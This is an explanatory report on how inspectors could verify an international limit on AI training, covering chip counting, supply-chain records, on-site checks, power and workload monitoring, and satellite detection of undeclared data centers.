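| Packaging plants | Components received, chips finished, rejects | Component suppliers' shipping records |
| Memory suppliers | Memory stacks made, by customer | Packaging plants' receipts |
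| Past training runs | Date, size in FLOP, chips used, site | Published models, cloud-computing bills, interviews with staff |

Scrapped chips need a strict rule, because an owner could report 5,000 working chips as broken and keep them. Under the draft treaty, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed, and owners may not resell its parts without permission.

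Chips in storage are hard to check from a distance because they draw no power and give off no heat. Large numbers of chips can also be idle for innocent reasons. Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to use, about 16 million of these were in operation and the other 4 million were in transit, in crates or being installed. Those 4 million are more than a hundred times what a 10^26 FLOP run needs, and a cheater could pass off a hidden stock as a delivery awaiting installation. Including arrival dates in the declaration would help, since few companies leave such expensive equipment in a warehouse for a year.

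The list of power connections should cover factories as well as declared data centers. Scher and colleagues give the example of aluminum smelters, which use as much electricity as a large data center, and suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted it into one.

Inspectors can check the declared number of chips against the developer's past training runs. If a developer declares 15,000 H100s but a model it trained in 90 days needed 32,500, the developer has to say whose chips did the rest of the work. This check only works for training runs that inspectors know about.

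### The supply chain as an accounting route

An AI chip passes through several companies before it reaches a data center. A chip factory prints circuits onto wafers, thin discs of silicon about 30 centimeters across, and each wafer is cut into rectangles called dies. The dies that do the calculations are called logic dies. Other companies stack memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the logic dies fast enough to keep them running. A packaging plant mounts the logic dies and the HBM side by side on a common base. A server maker then installs the finished chips in servers.

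Very few companies carry out some of these steps. In 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, NVIDIA designed the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Two or three companies dominated HBM, and the largest makers were SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants could run the TSMC process used for most AI chips at the time. Inspectors stationed at a few plants could therefore have seen most of the world's new AI chips before anyone bought them.

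Taiwan would have to cooperate, though it could hardly sign a treaty with China as an equal party. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Nonproliferation Treaty but already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

The supply chain also provides two records of each transfer, one from the seller and one from the buyer, and the number of components has to match the number of finished chips. Each of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the successors to the H100, contains two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. A packaging plant that reports 1 million finished Blackwells should have used 2 million dies and 8 million stacks. If its suppliers shipped it 8.4 million stacks, inspectors can ask to see the other 400,000, which would be enough for 50,000 more chips. The plant may have ruined some during assembly, but then it should have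 the rejects. To hide the 50,000 chips on paper, a cheater would have to falsify the records of several companies, often in different countries, and keep the ratios of components to chips correct.

The best component to count is the scarcest one, because a surplus of the others can't become working chips without it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and HBM, not logic dies, limited the output of AI chips in 2025. Counting HBM stacks would therefore have given a tighter upper limit on the number of hidden chips than counting wafers.

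Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five American companies could therefore supply most of a first worldwide count from their own asset registers. The remaining 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, belonged to others, including the owners whom the other side would most want to check.

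### How many AI chips exist?

Delaying the first count by a year would make it much larger. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equal to about 23 million H100s. If that is right, NVIDIA alone will add more computing capacity in 2026 than the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025, and a ledger opened in January 2027 would start with more than twice as much unrecorded capacity as one opened a year earlier.

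These totals are estimates, because chip companies do not consistently publish unit sales. For NVIDIA, Epoch AI starts with the company's revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated price. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most 90% confidence intervals is about twice the lower end. The database also does not subtract chips that owners have retired.

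NVIDIA has published enough data to partly test the method. Epoch AI calculated that NVIDIA had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China, while a statement by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, implies 3 million. Epoch AI's estimate was about 15% too low for the company with the best public data. The difference of 460,000 chips is many times what a large secret training run would need.

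Huang's actual figure was 6 million, because he counted the two logic dies in each Blackwell separately. The same problem affects figures for Chinese output. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that the Chinese company Huawei plans to make as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 1.5 million chips. Huawei's leading chips contain two logic dies each, so 1.6 million dies would make only about 800,000 of them, about half of Epoch AI's estimate. The declaration has to specify whether it counts dies, finished chips or servers.

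Estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 805,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI prefers a figure near the top of this range and suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. The disagreement could be as much about which chips to count as about how many were made, but an inspector with only these figures could not tell whether Huawei had made 600,000 chips that year.

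The accounts of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, show why a balance needs an opening stock. Cambricon reported making 127,673 chips in 2025 and selling 117,436, so about 10,000 should have gone into storage. The growth rates in the same report imply that in 2024 it sold about 39,000 chips but made only 25,000. Epoch AI attributes the difference to small chips for embedded devices. But if both totals cover the same products, the company must have sold about 14,000 chips from earlier stock. An outsider would need to know the size of the opening stock to calculate how many chips Cambricon has left.

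### A material balance with invented numbers

Suppose inspectors try to account for every chip that manufacturers have shipped to one country. The inputs below are invented. The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in each figure.

| Entry | Chips | Uncertainty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped | 5,000,000 | 1% | 50,000 |
| Scrapped | 200,000 | 20% | 40,000 |
| Found by inspectors | 4,750,000 | 0.2% | 9,500 |

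gap = 5,000,000 − 200,000 − 4,750,000 = 50,000

If the three errors are independent, their squares add:

standard error of the gap = √(50,000² + 40,000² + 9,500²) ≈ 65,000

The gap of 50,000 chips is smaller than its standard error. Even if no chips were missing, ordinary mistakes in the records would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. A government accused on this evidence could reasonably answer that record-keeping errors caused the gap. But 50,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 58 days.

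Inspectors could raise an alarm only at a gap that an honest country would reach just 5% of the time. In this example, that gap is about 106,000 chips. A country that had hidden 50,000 chips would trigger the alarm about one time in five, and one that had hidden the 32,500 needed for a 90-day run would trigger it about one time in eight.

Better shipping and scrapping records would help, but they would have to be extremely accurate. To have a 95% chance of detecting 32,500 missing chips at the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would need the standard error of the gap to be below 9,900. Because the physical count contributes 9,500, the records could have a combined standard error of only about 2,700 chips out of 5 million. Even the 1% in the table assumes that inspectors can read the manufacturers' books. If the figure for chips shipped were as uncertain as Epoch AI's public estimates typically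 are, its standard error would be more than a million.

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at plants that handle material in bulk. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium, some of which sticks to pipes and tanks, so its operators have to weigh, sample and estimate. If a plant separates 8 tons a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Honest bookkeeping can't remove this uncertainty, so inspectors at such plants also use cameras, seals and checks on the design.

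Chips are more like the fuel assemblies at a power reactor, which nuclear inspectors count individually. If each chip has a serial number, inspectors can do more than compare totals. They can match the serial numbers of chips that manufacturers shipped against those of chips scrapped or found. In the example, this would leave about 50,000 unmatched chips, each with a last known owner whom inspectors could question. Much of the 1% uncertainty would turn out to be lost paperwork that somebody could find.

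Matching serial numbers also catches errors that cancel out in the totals. If 30,000 chips have disappeared from a country's halls and the country has replaced them with 30,000 from an unrecorded source, the total is correct but 60,000 serial numbers fail to match.

Serial numbers also let inspectors sample for omissions, which they can't do with the declaration alone. They would draw numbers at random from the manufacturers' sales records and ask the state to show them those chips. If 1% of the chips shipped are missing from the declaration, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Scher and colleagues suggest such spot checks on sales data, partly so that foreign inspectors don't have to see every customer's purchases. A state might also be unable to show a chip because records were lost or the chip was scrapped without being reported, so inspectors would need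 to investigate each failure before treating it as evidence of concealment.

All of this depends on each number belonging to exactly one chip. An owner could put a copied number on a second chip, and a factory could make chips with no number.

### Chips sold before anyone kept a ledger

The first count has to cover millions of chips that companies sold when nobody was required to track them. Scher and Thiergart would start by establishing where chips are at one moment, through declarations and physical inspection, and then monitor them. Scher and colleagues also propose checking the count against sales records from the previous few years.

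Many companies hold these records. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that complete H100 servers made up only about 20% of NVIDIA's data center revenue. Other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, assembled or sold the rest. NVIDIA's books may therefore identify the server maker but not the customer who bought the server, and that customer may since have resold it. Inspectors would have to trace each chip through two or three sets of accounts, some belonging to companies that no longer exist.

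Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centers, so they may never sell those chips to an outside customer. The companies that manufacture the chips hold the independent record of them. Without that record, estimates can be very imprecise. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of older Amazon chips deployed in 2024 ranges from 200,000 to a million.

Some buyers also hid their purchases. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei got around American export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million logic dies made at TSMC. TSMC should have a record of making those dies, but perhaps not under Huawei's name. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will have used up the stockpile by the end of 2026. A declaration limited to finished chips would have missed the dies in storage, so the first declaration should also include unassembled dies and memory.

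Owners of smuggled chips have a reason to lie in the first declaration even if they plan to obey the agreement. A Chinese company that declares smuggled H100s gives the United States evidence against its suppliers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. An amnesty could remove this reason to lie. States would promise not to punish anyone for how they acquired chips declared within the first few months, and would treat undeclared chips found later as violations.

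Scher and colleagues propose compensation programs that would have an effect similar to an amnesty's, though they do not call for an amnesty as such. Governments would buy chips outright, or let owners keep them in monitored buildings and use them remotely, perhaps with subsidized electricity. They would also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody could repair them in secret. A state that joined could keep using and buying AI chips, while outsiders would lose access to new ones.

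The chemical weapons treaty offers a modest precedent for accepting late declarations. In 2003, six years after the treaty took effect, Albania declared an old stock of chemical agents it had found in a bunker. Other members did not punish it, and the United States helped pay to destroy the stock.

An amnesty rewards companies that broke export laws over competitors that obeyed them, and buyers who expect one may hurry to acquire smuggled chips before it begins. Negotiators would also have to decide whether owners must name their suppliers. Requiring names would help inspectors trace other chips from the same source but discourage some owners from coming forward.

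Payments and pardons would work best on owners who gain little from secrecy, such as a university with a forgotten cluster or a start-up that bought from a dubious dealer. A government planning a secret training run values its hidden chips far more than any compensation. An amnesty would still make that government easier to catch by clearing innocent mismatches from the ledger. In the worked example, if honest owners declared 40,000 of the 50,000 unmatched chips, inspectors could concentrate on the remaining 10,000.

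### A state that controls its own factories

Comparing two companies' records is useful only if the same government can't alter both. China is building a domestic supply chain for AI chips, which could let it do so. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, SMIC makes most of the new logic dies, and CXMT is expanding its production of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing capacity of NVIDIA's. But 4% of NVIDIA's output is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 27 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

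Several of the checks that work for NVIDIA's chips do not work for Huawei's. SMIC has no EUV machines and uses an older type of lithography, so inspectors cannot estimate how much it can make from ASML's EUV deliveries. Tracking HBM would cover only about half of Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use a slower kind of memory, which Huawei turned to because HBM was scarce. These chips are less suitable for training, but they would still count towards any limit on hardware. Another 80,000 or so would use smuggled HBM, which does not appear in any honest buyer's accounts.

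Counting wafers is no easier. SemiAnalysis conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimeters each, and a wafer has room for about 140 such dies. If half of them work (an invented figure), each wafer yields 35 chips. On Epoch AI's figures, an Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, so a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days would take 65,000 of them, or fewer than 1,900 wafers. Inspectors would have to notice that about a quarter of 1% of SMIC's advanced output for the year had gone to a product other than the one recorded, when similar production lines also make chips for phones.

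The list may also be missing some factories. Tom's Hardware describes two new plants dedicated to Huawei whose ownership is unclear. It also cites an estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, from the first step on the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC. At that pace, a producer of 1.5 million chips a year would have about a million part-finished chips at any moment, which the first declaration would need to include.

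Inspectors would therefore have to be inside the factories, and packaging plants are probably the best place. A logic die can't train anything until a packaging plant has joined it to memory, and inspectors could record each chip's serial number as it came off the line. Scher and colleagues find a partial precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, it let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain former missile plants, weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile as they left, and sometimes x-ray them. Watching the gates would not be enough for chips, because a chip fits in a coat pocket. The draft treaty would halt production at any plant where monitoring proved unworkable.

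Chinese inspectors would have no more reason to trust sales figures from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google, which answer to the US government, than American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's. For now, they could compare those figures with TSMC's wafer counts and with memory shipments from South Korea, though Taiwan and South Korea both depend on the United States for their defense. As more chip production moves to the United States, Chinese inspectors would need the same access to packaging plants there that American inspectors would want in China.

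## How could inspectors find missing or undeclared chips at declared sites?

Declared data centers are the easiest places to look for missing chips, because inspectors know their addresses and have a right to enter. In the earlier example, a company declares one data center with 100,000 H100s and wants to train a secret model with 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors would need to confirm that the listed chips are there, that the campus holds no others, and that nobody is using the listed chips for undeclared training.

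Inspectors would use the same counting, sealing and filming methods that the IAEA routinely uses at nuclear plants. Based on rough calculations, Baker expects the direct costs to be similar to those of nuclear inspection, or lower, if the rules covered only very large training runs in data centers. Operators may object to foreign inspectors near sensitive hardware, but he points out that states accepted this at nuclear sites.

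### Counting the listed chips

Software can read the serial numbers of all 100,000 chips in minutes. But the operator controls the software and could make it return whatever numbers are on the list. A more reliable check is to pick a server, have a technician slide it out, and read the numbers on the hardware. That takes the server out of service, so inspectors would do it for only a random sample.

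Suppose a fraction f of the listed chips is absent or false. Each random check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a good entry, so the chance that n checks all miss the problem is about (1 − f)^n. This gives:

chance of finding at least one bad entry ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of entries are bad, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed for the same chance rises quickly as the share of bad entries falls.

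| Share of listed chips absent or false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of listed chips that are missing and hardly at all on the length of the list, so sampling works well even for a whole country. If a state lists 5 million chips and has moved 32,500 of them (0.65%) to a secret site, inspectors need only about 460 random checks across all its data centers for a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip.

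The formula assumes independent checks, but chips sit eight to a server, and a cheater would probably remove whole servers. In that case, an inspector who reads 300 chips in 38 servers makes only 38 independent checks, and the chance of finding a 1% shortfall drops from 95% to 32%. Opening 300 servers and reading one chip in each would be better.

Inspectors have to choose the sample of chips themselves, after the operator has handed over its list of chips. They should run a short calculation on each chip they pick, because a broken chip can carry a valid serial number. They should visit neighboring sites on the same day, or the operator could truck the same servers from one to the next.

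### Seals and cameras between visits

A count is valid only for the day of the visit, so nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. A seal is a tag or loop of cable that nobody can open and close again without leaving a mark. It doesn't keep anyone out, but if it is intact at the next visit, inspectors can skip the recount.

Seals work best on material that is left undisturbed, but AI servers often need repairs. Meta reported 148 interruptions from faulty H100s while it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of them for 54 days. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s would have about 17 such faults a day, and technicians would often have to break seals to make repairs. Inspectors could instead seal things that should rarely be opened, such as crates of stored chips, empty halls and unused cable ducts.

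Cameras at the doors and loading docks are more practical for the working halls. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so moving thousands of them takes pallets and trucks that a camera would easily record. Single chips are much easier to carry out, so inspectors would still need to repeat the random count. Cameras also cover only the doors inspectors know about.

### Rooms, power feeds and network links

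Even a perfect check of the list of declared chips gives inspectors no evidence about whether a second hall holds another 32,500 H100s, so they have to sample something other than the list.

Inspectors should enter every lockable room on a campus, because random sampling works well for finding many small falsehoods but can easily miss one large one. If all the hidden chips are in one of 40 rooms, inspectors who enter 20 at random have only a 50% chance of finding them, and they would have to enter 38 to reach 95%. Entering every room requires a right of access to the whole campus, like the one the Additional Protocol gives on nuclear sites.

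Inspectors also need to check that a site has no undeclared rooms. Nuclear inspectors walk through a plant with its plans, and have used laser scanners to detect changes since an earlier visit. In a data center, inspectors could compare the outer dimensions of a building with the sum of the rooms inside and look for space that the plan doesn't explain. They should get the plan from the builder or the local permit office as well as the operator, because the operator could leave a hall off the drawing.

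How easily inspectors could spot a hidden hall depends on which chips it holds. At four servers to a rack, 32,500 H100s fill about a thousand racks, too many to disguise as a storeroom. But the same training run takes only 1,840 Rubin chips at 8-bit precision, which would fill 26 racks of 72 chips each and fit in a large office.

Inspectors could find a hidden room of chips by tracing cables. Every heavy power line from the site's substation should end at declared equipment, and the site's operator should be able to explain any line that runs behind a locked door. Inspectors could also trace fiber-optic network links, but this works less well because a hidden cluster needs a fast network only among its own chips. Its operators can bring in the training data and carry out the finished model on disks, so there may be no outside link to trace.

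### Comparing power and cooling with the declared load

At about 1.4 kW each, including cooling, the 100,000 declared H100s would draw 140 MW at full load, and the 32,500 hidden ones would draw another 45 MW. A reading of 185 MW at the site's main connection would be more than the declared chips could plausibly use.

A single meter can easily miss the hidden hall, though, because chips that serve a chatbot are not always busy. If the declared halls draw 95 MW on average, the hidden hall brings the total to 140 MW, exactly what inspectors would expect from the list. They would therefore need their own meters on the supply to each declared hall as well as on the main connection:

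unexplained power = site total − declared halls − other known loads

With meters accurate to 0.5%, the uncertainty in this difference would be under 1 MW if inspectors also measure the other loads well. They would notice the 45 MW hall, and also the 4.6 MW that the Rubin chips need. If the company stretched the run over a year and used 450 Rubin chips drawing little more than 1 MW, inspectors could easily mistake the difference for measurement error.

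The company might also supply the hidden hall from gas generators that bypass the meters. Inspectors can check for this by measuring heat, because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. They can calculate the heat from the flow and temperature of the water in the cooling pipes. If the water warms by 10°C, removing 45 MW takes about 1.1 tons of water per second. If more heat comes out of a building than metered electricity goes in, the building has a power source that inspectors haven't found.

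### Locating a chip by signal delay

Listed chips can also leave between visits. Location verification would let inspectors check on them remotely. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

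If a chip replies to a server within 1 millisecond, it must be within 150 kilometers of that server. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the true distance is usually under 100 kilometers. An operator can delay a reply to make a nearby chip seem far away, but can't make a distant chip seem near. A fast enough reply to a server in Texas can therefore prove that the chip is in Texas, not Asia.

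Signal delay can help inspectors find listed chips that have gone abroad or to a distant city, but it can't identify the building a chip is in. A reply that takes 5 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 750 kilometers, because network detours and the chip's own processing time add to the delay. If the chip is in a hall 300 meters further down the same fiber, the reply takes only 3 millionths of a second longer, which is probably less than the variation in how long a chip takes to sign. Inspectors therefore still have to find a second hall on foot.

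To prove that it is near a server, a chip needs a unique key that its owner can't extract, software that signs replies promptly, and a network connection. An owner who extracted the key could install it in a cheap computer near the server and move the chip anywhere. A chip that doesn't respond may be hidden, broken or switched off, so inspectors would have to ask to see it.

Members of both houses of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require location verification on advanced AI chips before export, starting within 180 days of becoming law. It covers exports because it is meant to stop smuggling, but an agreement with China would also have to cover chips that never leave the United States.

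In December 2025, NVIDIA described optional monitoring software that can estimate a chip's location from signal delay, starting with its Blackwell chips. Because customers choose whether to install it, the software can help owners worried about theft but is not enough for inspectors who suspect an owner of hiding chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is developing software that uses security features in existing chips to certify where they are. Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over suspected backdoors and cited American calls for tracking features. They would be unlikely to accept a system whose cryptographic keys were held by an American company, so a joint regime would need keys and servers that both sides could examine.

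### Auditing how a company allocates its chips

If the company takes the 32,500 chips for its secret run from those running the chatbot, every serial number, meter and location check will pass. Inspectors then have to account for how the data center used its 9 million chip-days. The secret run would use about a third of them.

Auditors would naturally start with the company's own records. Large operators use scheduling software that assigns chips to jobs and logs who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. Auditors could add up these logs and compare the total with the 9 million chip-days. They could also check the share that the company attributes to its customers against the bills it sent them.

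A company could best hide a training run by labeling it as research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $2 billion on running models for users, and that most of the research money went to work other than the final training of released models. Experiments vary widely and many fail, so a missing result is not suspicious. The company could log its secret run as several hundred unrelated experiments.

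Auditors can ask to meet the people who ran the largest of those experiments. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programs the most readily available verification methods because they don't need new technology, though how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A company that takes a third of its chips away from a busy service for three months would have trouble hiding that from its engineers, while a government laboratory with a small, vetted staff could keep such a diversion secret more easily.

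### Checking the declared work

Logs can be false, so researchers are developing technical checks on what the chips did. In one of these, called recomputation, the operator gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each piece of work when it is done and keeps the underlying data. Inspectors later pick a few pieces at random and have them rerun on a computer that both sides trust. If a result doesn't match its fingerprint, either the log entry is false or an error occurred. If a third of the declared work is invented, eight random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false entry.

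Recomputation does not reveal whether a company has exaggerated how long real work took. Suppose that serving the chatbot needs 6 million chip-days and the company claims 9 million. Every reply the inspectors recompute will still match. They also need an independent estimate of how long the work should have taken, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. If the estimate were off by 10%, up to 900,000 chip-days could go unnoticed, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company could also count the same work twice, so inspectors have to check the accounts for duplicates.

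Network records could also expose the secret run. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, while a chatbot's reply is a few kilobytes of text. Inspectors could put taps on the cables between groups of servers and look for traffic that the declared work would be unlikely to produce, such as constant data exchange among several hundred experiments declared as unrelated. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's site, proposes using such taps to establish which hardware processed each pass of data through a model, and when.

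Measuring power use is a cheaper way to detect undeclared training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of AI chip NVIDIA makes). He used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses the current inside. He fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work, which was idling and inference (running a finished model for users), and flagged anything that looked different. The system detected all 188 episodes in which he hid training by alternating it with inference, after a median of 3 seconds.

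It also raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips each had that rate, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. They could respond only when thousands of chips raised alarms together for hours, which a large training run should cause. The initial recording is a more serious weakness. When the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the system could learn to treat training as normal and then miss later training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors would have to control what the chips do during the recording.

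Other proposals aim to make secret training impractical instead of detecting it. In a common type of training, copies of a model produce answers, and the developer adjusts the model's weights according to how good the answers are. The developer then has to send the new weights to the chips that produce the next answers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that new weights disappear before they fully arrive. It guesses that developers would need at least a year to invent a way around such measures, but that putting the measures in place might also take about a year. The engineering company Amodo has published a first test of memory wipes. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, cites Amodo's work among recent efforts to show that chips run only permitted, finished models.

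### What a cryptographic proof would cost

Inspectors could use a cryptographic proof to check the work instead of repeating it on a trusted computer. The operator publishes a fingerprint of a model's weights, then produces a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint generated a given reply. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

In early November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) took up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in 17 seconds. The overhead of producing the proof was about 72 times per GPU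 compared with running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

Proving every reply would take too much computation, but inspectors need only a sample. If they asked for proofs of one request in 7,200, chosen at random after the operator had committed to its replies, the extra computation would be about 1%. A busy service would still produce thousands of proofs a day.

The larger obstacle is that the proofs don't fit the way companies run their models. FlashProve uses a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while ordinary services use rounded decimals. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version matched the whole-number version's top choice at every token, so an honest operator would fail a strict check unless it switched to the whole-number version. The code's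 release page describes it as an unmaintained research artifact, and Mint's *What is FlashProve?* notes that Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in products. However, Anthropic suggests in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) that such proofs could help verify agreements on the pace of AI development.

A proof shows that a certain model produced a certain reply but, like recomputation, doesn't show what else the chips did that day. To check that a declaration is complete, inspectors would still have to add up the proven work and compare it with the chip-days available.

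Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks until much more research is done. In the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes from this that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. That would be costly, but it would make declared sites much simpler to inspect. Inspectors could seal the racks, read the power meters, and ask the operator to explain any large draw.

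None of these methods can find chips at an undeclared site. If the company buys 32,500 H100s from a smuggler and runs them offline in a warehouse in another city, every check at the declared data center will still pass. The chip ledger might contain serial numbers that nobody can match to a chip, but inspectors could not use them to locate the warehouse.

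## Can an undeclared data center be found from outside?

The warehouse with 32,500 undeclared H100s would use about 45 MW of electricity and give off nearly all of it as heat. Its owner would also have to obtain the chips, pay for them and hire people to run them. Governments, researchers and journalists can look for these signs without a right to enter the building. Smaller sites use less power and give off less heat, so they are much harder to notice at 1 MW. Yet a site of about that size could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a year with Rubin chips. The signs left by purchases and hiring depend less on the size of the site.

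### Large sites in satellite images

Much of the public evidence on what satellites can show comes from Epoch AI. Its database covers 96 AI data centers, most of them in the United States. Epoch AI puts the combined capacity of their computing equipment at 15.1 gigawatts, an average of 157 megawatts per site.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts date a site's construction and estimate its size. They use free, low-resolution images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites to find when the land was cleared and the roofs were completed. In sharper images, they identify the type of cooling and count the cooling units and the fans on each one. A model converts these counts into an estimate of how much power the computers inside can use. The analysts can then work out the computing capacity from this estimate and the efficiency of the chips the owner probably installed.

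Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the capacity of one site in Nebraska at 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents, using regulatory filings and images. Epoch AI also estimates that Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio, draws roughly 691 MW. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's analysts based that estimate on land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of the cooling equipment.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that large data centers are discoverable because their chillers are hard to hide. This is convincing for sites of hundreds of megawatts. A large air-cooled chiller is about 12 meters long and removes 1 to 2 MW of heat, so a 237 MW site cooled this way would need well over a hundred. Few other buildings have that many. The largest sites also take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so satellites pass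 over them many times during construction.

However, Epoch AI's work tests how well analysts can measure a site more than how well they can find one. American developers announce their projects and apply for permits, so the analysts often know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the project as tracking construction within the United States, and notes that the published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images. Epoch AI published a report on Huawei's Horinger data center in China in November 2026, but that is a commercial site, not a secret one.

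The nuclear precedents have the same weakness. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, a research group that used commercial images to spot new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, but analysts had already been watching Lop Nur for decades.

### What remains visible at one megawatt

A 1 MW site holds about 690 H100s, or 400 Rubin chips in six racks. It needs only one large chiller and uses about as much electricity as a big hospital. Hotels, shopping centers, offices and small factories have similar equipment on their roofs, so an analyst could see the chiller in a sharp image and still not know what it was cooling.

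Wasil and colleagues suggest that image-recognition software could help with the search, as it has in nuclear monitoring. But the software would have to be extremely accurate to find small sites. As an invented example, suppose a country has 200,000 buildings with cooling equipment of this size, one of them is a secret data center, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the others. Inspectors would have about 2,000 false leads for one real site. If only 500 buildings had cooling equipment on the scale of Google's in Omaha, the same error rate would produce about five false leads.

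Infrared images have a similar limit. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising because the heat from AI chips is hard to mask. The heat sensors on US Landsat satellites average over squares about 100 meters on a side. Spread over four of those squares, 45 MW of heat is about 1,100 watts per square meter, roughly the strength of midday sun. One megawatt from a single square is 100 watts per square meter, less than the difference in absorbed sunlight between a dark roof and a light one. Night images remove the sunlight, and finer sensors would help. But cooling equipment carries much of the heat away in moving air or water vapor, so surfaces warm up less than these figures imply. There seems to be no published test of how small a data center analysts can detect this way.

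Sites of tens of megawatts fall between these cases. A 45 MW site would need at least about 20 large chillers, which an analyst could find, but some chip factories, chemical plants and ordinary data centers need as many. Even at hundreds of megawatts, an analyst can't tell from an image whether the computers are training a model or storing videos.

### Electricity records

Analysts can estimate how much computing a data center does from how much electricity it receives. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could get the electricity figures by spying on the grid operator or by placing its own measuring devices on the grid. Placing the devices would normally require the host state's permission.

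National electricity totals are too coarse to reveal an undeclared data center. China uses roughly 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 1,100 GW, and a 45 MW site would add 0.004% to that. Records of individual grid connections are much more useful, because a 45 MW customer normally needs its own substation on a high-voltage line, and a country has few enough such customers that analysts could try to account for each one. These records would help less with a 1 MW site, which can connect to the ordinary local network. Steady demand day and night would not be enough to identify a data center, because cold stores, chemical plants and bitcoin mines have it too.

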